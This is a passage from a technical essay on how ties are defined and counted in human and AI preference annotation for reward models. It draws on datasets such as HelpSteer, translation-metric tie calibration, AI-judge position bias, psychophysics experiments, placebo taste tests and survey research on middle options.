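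Each annotator had to write a short justification, and some wrote that the two replies were equal, although the form didn't let them choose a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues removed the roughly 7.6% of justifications that didn't state which reply was better, including those that called the replies equal.

The finished dataset still has ties of a sort. Three to five annotators label each pair on a scale from −3 (first reply much better) to 3 (second reply much better), with no 0. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take the three labels closest to each other, discard the pair if those labels span more than two points, and otherwise round their average to the nearest whole number. They report that 22% of pairs receive a 0. This happens only when two of the three annotators slightly prefer one reply and the third slightly prefers the other, because labels on opposite sides of zero and no more than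 two points apart must be −1 and 1. None of the three called the replies equal, and a majority vote among them would have produced a winner. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues exclude these pairs from training as low-confidence preferences.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same seven options for a dataset of about 40,000 pairs. They removed a pair if any annotator chose "Neither response is valid". They released the pairs whose scores averaged to 0 with the label A = B but didn't train reward models on them. Someone who downloads the data and treats A = B as an ordinary tie would give half-votes to pairs on which annotators disagreed.

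This label is more common in some parts of the dataset than in others. In the parts that cover general questions, science and code, overall preferences cluster around −2 and 2, while in the multilingual part they peak near 0. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and Scale AI, which supplied the others, might train people to give stronger judgments. The multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, might also be easier, leaving smaller differences between models. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose labels peak at 0, and the code prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones.

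### Midpoints and equal scores

Lambert gives the standard five-point scale, on which 3 means "tie" and the other numbers mark a weak or strong preference for one reply. An annotator who picks 3 has compared the two replies and reported no preference. Another way is to have annotators score each reply separately and call the pair a tie if the scores match.

HelpSteer2 allows a direct comparison of two definitions, because annotators rated the helpfulness of each reply on a five-point scale before they compared the pair. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that the second reply had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, so the scores were equal in the remaining 26.8%. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, the annotators still showed a consistent preference for one reply. Another 7.4% of pairs had different scores but an overall preference of 0. Together,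 these figures imply roughly the following shares of all pairs:

| | Overall preference is 0 | Overall preference for one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Equal helpfulness scores | 14.6% | 12.2% |
| Different helpfulness scores | 7.4% | 65.8% |

The two definitions produce similar tie rates, 27% and 22%, but often for different pairs. Only about 43% of the pairs that are ties under at least one definition are ties under both. This is partly because a five-point scale is coarse, so two replies can both deserve a 3 even though one is visibly better. A ten-point scale would probably give fewer equal scores.

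Averaging several scores creates another kind of tie. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and developers have turned them into preferences by comparing the averages. Two replies tie if, for example, one scores a point higher on honesty and a point lower on helpfulness, and their other scores are equal.

### Cut-offs on automatic scores

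Automatic scores with many decimal places are almost never exactly equal, so producing ties from them requires a cut-off, a gap below which two scores count as the same. The best-documented method comes from machine translation, where developers score translations with programs called metrics. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) tested how well these metrics reproduce human judgments, including ties.

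In their data, expert translators marked the errors in each translation, and two translations tie if they have the same error score, so the humans didn't choose ties either. Ties occurred in 53% of English-German pairs, and in about three quarters of those ties neither translation had any errors. A reader might still prefer one of two error-free translations for its style, but an error score can't reflect that preference unless the expert marks the weaker style as an error.

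On the same English-German pairs, the share of exact ties ranged from 0.7% for the metric Metric-X to 71.9% for MaTESe. Metric-X outputs finely graded numbers, while MaTESe predicts individual errors and adds them up by severity, so its scores take only a few values. Neither share measures how similar the translations are. The way ties were handled could also change how good a metric appeared. One older statistic, which runs from −1 to 1, counted a metric's tie as a mistake whenever the human scores differed. Deutsch and colleagues found that breaking MaTESe's ties at random raised its result from −0.459 to about 0.15, although random choices add no information.

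Their remedy, tie calibration, chooses the cut-off from the data. The program lists the score gaps between translations and tries each as a cut-off, treating any pair with a gap no larger than that as a tie. It keeps the cut-off at which the metric matches the human scores on the most pairs, either by ranking the two translations correctly or by correctly calling a tie.

An example in their paper has six translations with human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, which a metric scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Of the 15 pairs, six are human ties. The metric scores none of them as ties but ranks the other nine correctly, so it matches the human scores on 60% of pairs. If gaps of 1 or less count as ties, the metric gains three correct ties and loses two correct rankings, which raises the match to 67%. A cut-off of 2 also gives 67%, and a cut-off of 3 brings it back to 60%. The calibration therefore can't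 determine whether a gap of 2 should count as a tie, because both answers fit the human scores equally well.

A calibrated cut-off also depends on how many human ties the dataset contains. On the English-German data, a dummy metric that scores every pair as a tie matches the human scores 53.4% of the time, and the best real metric reaches only 60.5% after calibration. When Deutsch and colleagues calibrated the metric BLEURT-20 on translations from two different years, the cut-off carried over fairly well for English-German but not for Chinese-English. They suspect this is because human ties made up 23% of the Chinese-English pairs in one year and 41% in the other. They accept this limitation because they aim to compare metrics fairly on one dataset. They also point out that the resulting ties are not transitive, as with Luce's cups of coffee.

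A developer can apply the same kind of rule to a reward model's scores. A cut-off of 0.01 on the average gap makes the HH-RLHF pairs about running and buying a suit both ties, while a cut-off of 0.001 makes only the suit pair a tie.

### AI judges and the order of the replies

When a language model compares two replies, its choice can depend on which one comes first. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite a range of 25% to 75% for this position bias in GPT-4 and Claude. Their human annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. A common precaution is to run the model's comparison twice, swapping the order of the replies, and to record a tie if it picks a different reply the second time.

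Suppose the judge perceives A as better than B by an amount d, which is negative if B seems better, and adds a bonus b to whichever reply comes first. It picks A in first place if d + b is above zero, and A in second place if d − b is above zero. The two verdicts contradict each other, producing a tie, exactly when d is between −b and b. The position bias therefore acts as a neutrality threshold, although the judge never reports that the replies are close. If a developer halves the bias, this range becomes half as wide and some ties turn into wins, even though the replies and the judge's view of their quality stay the same.

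Randomness in the judge's answers adds ties. An AI judge with no position bias, whose verdicts each follow the Bradley-Terry formula independently, would contradict itself on half of all pairs with equal scores and on 39% of pairs with a score difference of 1.

### The definitions side by side

| Scheme | Wording or rule | Who or what decides | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | "Tie" if the clips look about the same; "can't tell" if they are hard to evaluate | Contractor | A tie becomes a half-vote; a "can't tell" is left out |
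| *Llama 2* | "Negligibly better / unsure", after a forced choice | Annotator | The winner stays, with a smaller margin |
| LMArena | "Tie" or "both bad", with no fixed definition | Visitor | 0.5 for a tie; 0.5 or 0 for "both bad", depending on the analyst |
| NVIDIA | "Tie" as the midpoint of five options; "both bad" and skipping are separate | Annotator | The vote updates both models' ratings |
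| HelpSteer2-Preference | No tie option; three labels average to 0 | Rounding rule | Excluded from training |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | The same, labeled A = B | Rounding rule | Released, but not used to train reward models |
| Deutsch and colleagues, human scores | Equal error scores | Experts mark errors; a program compares the scores | Counts as a true tie when testing metrics |
| Deutsch and colleagues, metric scores | A gap no larger than the cut-off | Cut-off fitted to the human scores | Correct if the human scores also tie |
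| Order swap | The two verdicts contradict each other | A program compares the AI judge's verdicts | Recorded as a tie |

An invented pair of replies shows how much the definition of a tie matters. A user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. Reply A gives three steps: let the wax harden, scrape it off, and iron the stain through a paper towel. Reply B gives the same steps and adds that wax stains are common after dinner parties.

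| Definition | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues' wording, applied to text | The annotator thinks the replies look about the same | Tie |
| HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines | Three annotators find no other difference and pick the shorter reply | A is slightly better |
| Metric with a cut-off of 0.04 | The metric gives A 0.80 and B 0.86 | B wins |
| AI judge with swapped order | The judge picks whichever reply comes first | Tie |

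Each outcome follows from the scheme's rule. Raising the cut-off to 0.1 would turn B's win into a tie, and an AI judge with less position bias might pick the same reply both times.

The fourth premise of the argument for a tie option, that a tie means the same thing whoever gives it, is therefore false for ties from different schemes. Ties make up 29.4% of a set of Arena conversations, 22% of pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference average to 0, and 53% of the English-German translation pairs have equal error scores. These percentages measure different things, so they can't show which dataset has the most closely matched pairs. A developer who merges such datasets and counts every tie as 0.5 treats a split vote, two flawless translations and a visitor's undefined "tie" as the same observation. The premise could still hold among annotators who use the same form and instructions, because differences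 between schemes aren't evidence against that narrower claim.

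## Why annotators draw the line in different places

Two annotators with the same form and the same instructions can disagree about how large a difference must be before it is worth reporting. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the nineteenth century with weights, lights and lines, and food scientists study them with chips and juice. Their experiments bear on the second and third premises of the argument for a tie option. The second premise is that people who have to choose guess at random on pairs where they see no difference worth a preference. The third is that people who can answer "tie" do so on all of those pairs and no others.

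### Correct answers without confidence

In *On Small Differences in Sensation*, Peirce and Jastrow (1885) tested on themselves how well people judge differences that they don't notice. A converted post-office scale pressed on the subject's fingertip. An operator, out of the subject's sight, either added a small weight and then removed it, or removed it and then put it back. A shuffled pack of red and black cards determined the order, and the subject had to say which order the operator had used. The subject also rated their confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no preference for either answer, "so that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

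| Subject and size of the extra weight | Judgments | Share with zero confidence | Correct at zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce, 15 to 60 g | 1,125 | 63% | 62% |
| Jastrow, 15 to 60 g | 1,975 | 57% | 70% |
| Jastrow, 5 to 20 g | 1,675 | 93% | 67% |

Of the 3,389 zero-confidence answers, 2,257 (67%) were correct, where blind guessing would give 50%. Peirce and Jastrow were their own subjects, and Jastrow unconsciously kept count of the two kinds of trial and answered accordingly. That may have helped a little, but Peirce's answers were also well above chance. They think that a faint sensation was present and that the subject overlooked it.

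The second premise is therefore false for weights. If Peirce and Jastrow had offered a tie option, most of their answers would presumably have been ties, and the information about which order was correct would have been lost. In the earlier example with 50 votes for the first model, 20 for the second and 30 ties, counting ties as half-votes gives the first model 65%. If two thirds of the undecided people leaned toward the first model, a forced choice would give it 70%. The lean may be weaker for written replies because people can want different things from a reply, whereas which weight is heavier doesn't depend on who is judging.

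Jastrow's confidence also depended on what else was in the series. When the extra weights were reduced from 15–60 g to 5–20 g, the share of zero-confidence answers rose from 57% to 93%. The smaller differences would explain some of this rise, but Peirce and Jastrow report that Jastrow's judgment had improved by then. They attribute his loss of confidence to his no longer having a fresh memory of how a 60 g difference felt. An annotator who moves from a batch with some obvious winners to a batch of close pairs might also answer "tie" more often than the smaller differences alone would justify.

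### A threshold in the answer

Peirce and Jastrow wanted to refute the existence of a difference threshold, a smallest difference that a person can perceive. If such a threshold existed, people would be wrong as often as right below it. They found instead that errors followed the normal curve down to the smallest differences they tried. Average confidence also rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of being right. In the Bradley-Terry model, that quantity is the score difference.

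Fechner and most early experimenters let people answer that two stimuli were equal. Fechner used the half-vote, counting an undecided answer as half right and half wrong. The "equal" option fell out of use when signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under noise, reached psychology. Experimenters then mostly told people to choose one stimulus and to guess when uncertain.

In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) point out that the standard theories of two kinds of judgment contradict each other. In the theory of choosing, a person picks whichever stimulus seems greater and is never undecided. In the theory of same-or-different judgments, the same person answers "same" whenever the perceived difference is close to zero. Telling people to guess when uncertain also makes little sense if they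 are never uncertain.

The weight experiments and the long use of "equal" are compatible if the threshold applies to how people answer, not to what they perceive. A person can have some impression of every difference, however faint, and still choose a winner only when that impression is strong enough. How strong it must be can change with the instructions, the available answers or recent experience, while perception stays the same.

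### The indecision model

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana describe a judgment in three stages. First, each stimulus has an effect on the observer that varies around an average. D is the effect of the second stimulus minus the effect of the first. Its average is m, the true difference, and its variance is 2 because each effect has a variance of 1.

Second, the observer compares D with two boundaries, δ₁ and δ₂. Below δ₁ they judge the first stimulus to be greater, above δ₂ they judge the second to be greater, and in between they are undecided:

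P(first) = Φ((δ₁ − m) / √2)

P(undecided) = Φ((δ₂ − m) / √2) − Φ((δ₁ − m) / √2)

P(second) = 1 − Φ((δ₂ − m) / √2)

As before, Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Unlike the Rao-Kupper threshold, these boundaries need not be equally far from zero. Suppose the two stimuli are identical, so that m = 0. An observer with boundaries at −1.5 and 1.5 is undecided 71% of the time and picks each stimulus about 14% of the time. An observer with boundaries at −2 and 1 has a band of the same width but needs less evidence to choose the second stimulus than to choose the first. This observer is undecided almost as often, at 68%, but picks the second stimulus 24% of the time and the first only 8%.

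Third, the observer turns the judgment into an answer. With three answers available, an undecided observer can report being undecided, barring slips such as pressing the wrong key. Under forced choice, they must pick a stimulus and may favor one position. If the observer with boundaries at −1.5 and 1.5 picks the first stimulus in only 20% of undecided cases, they will choose it in 29% of identical pairs. An observer who is never undecided, but whose single boundary is at −0.8 instead of 0, would choose it equally often.

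This makes forced choices that favor one position hard to interpret. NVIDIA's annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, who had no tie option, preferred the second reply somewhat more often than the first. They may have needed less evidence to prefer the second reply, in which case the position bias affects pairs on which they had a view. Or they may have had no view on some pairs and tended to pick the second reply, in which case the bias comes only from pairs they would have called ties.

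### Two answers or three

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana compared the formats by simulating observers with known boundaries and trying to recover those boundaries from the answers. They drew 2,000 sets of parameters and gave each simulated observer 880 trials, 40 for each of 11 stimulus levels in each of the two orders. Estimates from three-answer data were closest to the true values, followed by estimates from same-or-different answers. Estimates from forced choices were very poor, because many combinations of boundaries and guessing habits fit the forced choices equally well.

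The simulated observers followed the indecision model, which favors a format with an "undecided" answer. They also had wide bands, and with the values used, each would be undecided on at least 84% of identical pairs. A person with a narrower band guesses less under forced choice, so adding a third answer would make less difference.

Real observers in the same article differed. In one experiment, three people looked for a faint pattern in one of two displays and could answer that they were undecided. One person's boundaries were shifted toward the first display, another's toward the second, and the third's were roughly symmetric. When people compared the contrast of two visible patterns, the width of the undecided band also varied between them. The groups were small, but each person judged hundreds of pairs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

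In another experiment, two people compared the lengths of a vertical line and a horizontal one. Orientation is known to affect how long a line looks, and a statistical model that assumed no such effect fit their three-answer data badly. But their forced choices fit almost equally well with or without that assumption, provided that the model allowed for indecision and biased guesses. A developer who wants to know whether annotators perceive a difference between two models or merely have a habit in how they answer could run into the same problem with forced choices.

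*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (2019) challenges the idea of an undecided zone. It compared the indecision model with a signal detection model that has a single boundary, using 19 sets of judgments with a clear decision bias. After a penalty for extra parameters, the single-boundary model did better in 18 sets, and in all 19 when the indecision model's boundaries had to be symmetric. But the participants had to choose between two answers, and García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana argue that this kind of comparison can't settle the question when choices are forced. If both models fit nearly equally well, the penalty will favor the one with fewer parameters, whether or not people were ever undecided.

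García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana advise against forced choice, while Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend it. Their positions are closer than they look because they treat ties differently. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's simulations counted each tie as half a vote, whereas García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana keep "undecided" as a separate outcome and estimate each observer's boundaries. Estimating those boundaries takes hundreds of judgments per person and stimuli whose physical differences the experimenter controls. Annotation projects can collect the judgments, but they can't set the quality of a reply in the same way.

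### Preferences between identical products

Taste researchers check the third premise with placebo pairs, in which both samples are the same product. Anyone who states a preference is reporting a difference that doesn't exist, or at most a chance variation between samples from the same batch.

In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of identical samples. When the samples were potato chips and the form had one "no preference" option, about 30% of people chose it and about 70% reported a preference. Listing the option first, second or third made no significant difference. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans did.

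Offering two or three versions of "no preference" raised their combined share to as much as 60%. Random choices would give similar figures: 33% when one of three options is "no preference", and 60% when three of five are. People probably don't answer entirely at random, but they may take several such options as a sign that having no preference is normal. Adding "both good" and "both bad" to an annotation form could therefore raise the share of pairs without a winner even if nobody's view of the replies changes.

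In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) tested chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies, and again found that a majority of people stated preferences between identical samples. Kim and colleagues also had people rate each sample separately, on a nine-point liking scale or on a six-point scale that combined liking with intention to buy. Both scales produced somewhat fewer false preferences than a direct question, and the six-point scale produced the fewest. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its having fewer categories, which makes two ratings more likely to match.

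Kim and colleagues attribute false preferences to hidden demand characteristics, which are cues in a test that suggest what kind of answer the experimenter expects. A person who is given two samples and asked which is better may reasonably assume that they differ. In the indecision model, the person's band may be narrow, so that noise often moves D across a boundary, or they may be undecided and name a winner anyway, although the form lets them say they are undecided. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's simulations allowed for such misreports in at most 2% of cases. If the second explanation accounts for much of the 70%, misreporting is far more common among people tasting chips than in those simulations.

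Some people also answer "no preference" when they can tell the products apart. Lam, King and colleagues (2018) had 90 consumers compare two chips and two fruit drinks that really differed, using three kinds of preference test. In each kind, fewer than 30% chose "no preference", including some who could distinguish the samples and some who couldn't. People who answered consistently within one kind of test often contradicted themselves in another. The third premise therefore fails in both directions in these studies, because many people don't use the option when there is no difference and some use it when they notice one.

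Annotators can easily spot two identical written replies, so the taste results are more relevant to replies that express the same content in different words, where an annotator cannot quickly confirm that nothing important differs.

### Moving and measuring the threshold

Hidden demand characteristics may push people to name a winner. Xia, Rivera-Quintero and colleagues (2014) tried to reverse this push in taste tests, in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*. A developer could try something similar by telling annotators that many pairs don't differ enough to justify a preference.

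Such instructions would probably produce more ties on identical pairs, but they wouldn't necessarily make labels more accurate, since most annotation pairs aren't identical. The table shows what would happen to a pair with a score difference of 2 if the instructions widened the band in a Rao-Kupper model. When annotators have to choose a winner on such a pair, they pick the better reply 88% of the time.

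| Ties on identical pairs | Threshold | Picks the better reply | Picks the worse reply | Answers "tie" | Average if a tie counts as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.62 | 79.9% | 6.8% | 13.3% | 0.87 |
| 60% | 1.39 | 64.9% | 3.3% | 31.8% | 0.81 |
| 85% | 2.51 | 37.5% | 1.1% | 61.4% | 0.68 |

Instructions that raise the tie rate on identical pairs from 30% to 85% would also turn most labels on this clearly unequal pair into ties. A developer who tests new instructions only on identical pairs would see the improvement but miss the added ties on unequal pairs.

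Worked borderline examples are more specific. A guideline could include the two replies about removing candle wax and explain that a remark about dinner parties isn't enough for a preference. Annotators would then treat that kind of padding the same way. They would still learn little about how to weigh a friendlier tone against a small factual slip, because each example covers only one kind of difference. Jastrow's loss of confidence is also a reason to repeat examples during a long session, since people may judge by the differences they remember.

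Developers can mix calibration items, which are pairs whose answer they already know, into ordinary work and use them to remove annotators. *Paired preference tests* (2011) describes using a placebo pair to identify and eliminate consumers who avoid "no preference", which greatly reduces the sample. Only 30% of people chose "no preference" for identical chips. If the same share of annotators pass, a developer who wants 100 has to recruit about 330. The people who remain may also differ from the rest in ways that affect their preferences.

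Calibration items can also be used to measure each annotator's tie threshold without excluding anyone, but a precise estimate takes many items. An annotator who ties on 30% of equal pairs will usually tie on between 10% and 50% of a sample of 20. In the Rao-Kupper model, those rates correspond to thresholds of 0.2 and 1.1. With 100 items, the range narrows to about 21% to 39%.

Pooling people's answers reduces the error, and food researchers use a pooled figure as a baseline. *Be your own placebo* (Alfaro-Rodriguez, Angulo and O'Mahony, 2007) proposed a double preference test to establish how people answer when there is nothing to prefer. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) discusses the "identicality norm", the share of people who state a preference between identical products. Suppose 70% state a preference between identical chips,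 but 90% state one between two real recipes and split evenly. The recipes look tied overall, yet more people state a preference than the norm predicts, which suggests groups with opposite tastes. Christensen and colleagues warn that an earlier test of this kind gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample. The norm can also depend on the product category, so a baseline from coding questions might not apply to poems.

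Survey researchers also use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases. Respondents rate these cases on the same scale that they use for themselves, and their ratings show how they use the scale. A version for annotation could ask annotators to compare a good reply with copies of it that contain one, two, three or four minor errors. If one annotator answers "tie" for copies with at most one error and another for copies with up to three, a tie from the first annotator is stronger evidence that two replies are similar in quality.

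The method assumes that both annotators notice the errors, consider them equally serious, and apply the same standard to ordinary pairs. Even if they do, when the second annotator calls an ordinary pair a tie, the developer learns that the gap is probably less than three errors, but not which reply the annotator leaned toward.

### Options defined by a share of people

The remaining remedy defines each option by a number. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that "75% of the population think response y1 is better than response y2". "Slightly worse" means 25%. They assign 50% to "same", 100% to "better" and 0% to "worse". The reward model trains on these values as target probabilities.

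This wording gives annotators a common unit. If two people both believe that 60% of readers would prefer reply A, both should answer "same" because 50% is the nearest of the five values, however reluctant either usually is to call a tie. But annotators now have to forecast other people's opinions instead of reporting their own, and they may be poor at it. An annotator who strongly prefers A but thinks that readers are evenly divided should also answer "same". Liu, Pan and colleagues did not try the wording on annotators.

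Let p be the share of the population that prefers A, and let Z be the value of a randomly chosen annotator's label. Liu, Pan and colleagues base their mathematics on the single assumption that Z averages to p for every pair, whichever options the form has. If p is 0.8 and the options are 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, 60% of annotators could answer "better" (1) and 40% "same" (0.5), because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but the average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

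If the assumption holds, then with unlimited data every set of options leads to the same reward model. With limited data, finer options help because they make labels less noisy. In the example, the variance of a label is 0.16 with two options and 0.06 with three. More generally, Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that, for the usual training loss, Rademacher complexity (a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise) is never higher with finer labels than with binary ones.

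They tested this with simulated annotators. A large reward model scored the replies in a public preference dataset, and a program converted each score difference into a probability and drew labels from it. They then trained two small reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, on each kind of label. The table gives their accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models.

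| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three options | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five options | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On RewardBench, adding a tie option improved accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models, while going from three options to five added less than one point. On the original dataset, the differences were tiny. In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on the original dataset was higher with 25%, 50% or 75% ties than with none. On RewardBench, the results were mixed. The Gemma model's accuracy rose from 83.2% without ties to 84.9% with 25% ties, but fell to 82.4% with 75%. When every pair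 was a tie, both models failed, because giving every reply the same score fits such data perfectly.

In all these experiments, the program drew labels that satisfied the assumption by design. It is doubtful that people's labels satisfy it, because their thresholds differ. If the assumption holds for both a forced choice and a three-option form, the share of forced choices for A must equal the share of "A is better" answers plus half the share of ties. This requires the people who would answer "tie" to split evenly when they have to choose. The assumption therefore implies the second premise, at least on average, but Peirce and Jastrow's undecided answers split two to one.

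In the threshold table above, the average label should be 0.88 for every annotator, but it is 0.87 for the annotator with the lowest threshold and 0.68 for the one with the highest. A reward model trained only on the labels from the highest-threshold annotator would estimate a score difference of about 0.8 instead of 2. Adding annotators doesn't remove this error, because a threshold always moves the average toward 0.5, unlike the guesses about the ox, which were wrong in both directions. Avoiding ties, the habit that taste researchers try to correct, does less harm here than overusing them, because false preferences on identical pairs still average to 0.5 if the order of the items is random.

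Giving all annotators the same threshold wouldn't satisfy the assumption either. If they all know that 60% of people prefer A and follow the proposed wording exactly, they all answer "same", and the average is 0.5. To reach 0.6, two in five would have to answer "slightly better". Some variation in thresholds can therefore make the average more accurate, provided that the thresholds are spread around the right value and each kind of pair gets a similar mix of annotators. The second condition can fail when different companies supply the annotators for different parts of a dataset, as they did for HelpSteer3-Preference. If one company's annotators have higher thresholds, the reward model will learn smaller score differences for their part of the data, even if the replies differ just as much.

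## What a tie label can mean

The fourth premise, that a tie means the same thing whoever gives it, could fail even if every annotator had the same threshold, because people also answer "tie" for reasons unrelated to the size of a difference. An annotator who knows nothing about chess may call two explanations of an opening a tie because they can't tell that one is full of mistakes. A strong player may call another pair a tie because both are wrong.

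### Seven reasons to answer "tie"

The table gives an invented example of each reason, with a question that a developer could ask afterwards.

| Reason | Example | Follow-up question | Answer that points to this reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Both replies name Canberra as the capital of Australia, in almost the same words | Here is one reply with a small improvement. Is it now the better one? | Yes |
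| Difference too small to notice | One of two long summaries leaves out a minor figure | Here are both texts with the differences marked. Is one better? | Yes, the complete one |
| No opinion | An annotator who doesn't play chess compares two explanations of an opening | Is your opinion in the middle, or do you have none? | None |
| Strong reasons on both sides | One reply to a worried patient is accurate but cold, and the other is kind but vague about the risks | What is the best reason for choosing each reply? | A weighty reason for each |
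| Incomparability | One wedding toast is funny and the other is moving | Here is a clearly funnier version of the funny toast. Does it beat the moving one? | No |
| Both bad | Both replies give a wrong year for the first moon landing | Would you give either reply to the user? | No |
| Fatigue | One reply skips half the question, but the annotator has already judged 200 pairs | After a break: which reply is better? | The complete one, without hesitation |

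The reasons can overlap. Two replies with a wrong year may be equally bad, and an annotator who sees strong arguments for each reply may conclude that they balance exactly. Annotators may also misjudge why they chose a tie. Even so, a developer who asked these questions about a few hundred ties would learn a lot about the other ties.

Counting a tie as half a vote for each response works for the two Canberra replies and does little harm for the summaries. For the chess pair, it records a judgment that the annotator never made. For the pair from the end of a long session, it hides the fact that one response was clearly better.

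### Ties that hide "I don't know"

Survey researchers have the same problem with the middle option on a scale. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) tested what people mean when they choose it. Interviewers asked 1,029 members of the British public, face to face, how satisfied they were with the performance of the European Commission. Of these, 312 (30%) answered "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", and another 294 said unprompted that they didn't know.

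The interviewers then asked the people in the middle whether they didn't really have an opinion or would say "I have an opinion which is right in the middle on this issue". Only 16% chose the opinion in the middle. That is about 50 people, so roughly 5% of everyone asked had a neutral opinion, although 30% had chosen the middle. Similar questions about nanotechnology and genetically modified food gave 13% and 25%.

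Adding a "can't tell" button may not solve this. In a second survey, Sturgis and colleagues showed a random half of the respondents a card that listed "don't know" as an answer. On the European Commission question, the share of "don't know" answers rose by seven percentage points, but the share of middle answers stayed the same. Middle answers did not drop on the question about modified food either. Annotators who can't tell could therefore still choose "tie" on a form that has separate buttons for the two, like the one Christiano and colleagues used.

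Sturgis and colleagues think people choose the middle option to avoid admitting ignorance. Among people without an opinion, those who chose the middle reported more interest in politics or science than those who immediately said "don't know", although the difference for nanotechnology narrowly missed statistical significance. If people had chosen the middle to save effort, the less interested should have chosen it more often.

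These figures probably overstate the problem for annotation. Sturgis and colleagues deliberately picked obscure topics on which many people would have no opinion, whereas an annotator can see both replies and has no interviewer to impress. But annotators who think their employer checks their work still have a reason to appear competent. The wording of the label also matters. "Neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" is literally true of someone who has never thought about the European Commission, and "no preference" is literally true of an annotator who doesn't play chess. An "equally good" button may attract fewer people without an opinion, because it doesn't literally describe their position.

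*Middle Alternatives Revisited* describes an earlier experiment that asked people in the middle which way they leaned. When the researchers grouped those who admitted to a lean with those who had stated a mild opinion, the answers became less valid as a measure of attitudes. A forced choice can recover a faint impression, as it did in Peirce and Jastrow's weight experiments, but an annotator with no impression at all can only guess.

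*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, examines whether annotators' answers are preferences at all. It uses the survey-research term "non-attitude" for an answer that someone gives without holding an opinion. The evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored single replies from 1 to 100, and some scored the same reply more than once. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

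The paper examines 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical prompt and reply differed by at least 15 points. It classifies 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. The paper selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all answers. The classification depends heavily on content. The paper treats a large swing on a greeting as a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, but treats a similar swing on a controversial question as a constructed preference.

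Answers without a preference behind them don't necessarily cancel out. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference in ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

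A tie option, which neither dataset had, would make non-attitudes harder to detect. A person without an opinion who has to give a score may give a different one each time, but with a tie button they can answer "tie" every time and look consistent.

### Reasons on both sides and missing context

Language researchers have drawn a similar distinction in natural language inference, a task in which annotators read two statements and decide whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither ("neutral"). Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, argue that the neutral label covers two incompatible judgments. An annotator gives a "true neutral" after finding no strong reason for either of the other labels, and a "conflicting neutral" after finding strong reasons for both. In one of their examples, the answer depends on which way two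 embracing people are facing. They face opposite directions in an ordinary hug, but the same direction if one hugs the other from behind.

The distinction also applies to ties. An annotator may choose "tie" because there is no reason to prefer either reply, as with the two Canberra replies, or because there are good reasons to choose each, as with the two replies to the worried patient. A scale with "tie" in the middle puts both answers at the same point.

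The evidence that annotators' labels contain both kinds is weaker. Existing datasets don't record why annotators chose "neutral", so Nighojkar and colleagues used agreement between annotators as a substitute. They counted a neutral item as true if most or all of its annotators agreed, and as conflicting if fewer did. They trained five language models to sort items into four classes, and the models did better when the neutral class was split this way than when all low-agreement items were put in a single "disagreement" class. However, the models also did better when one of the other two labels was split instead, so the result is mainly an argument against the catch-all class.

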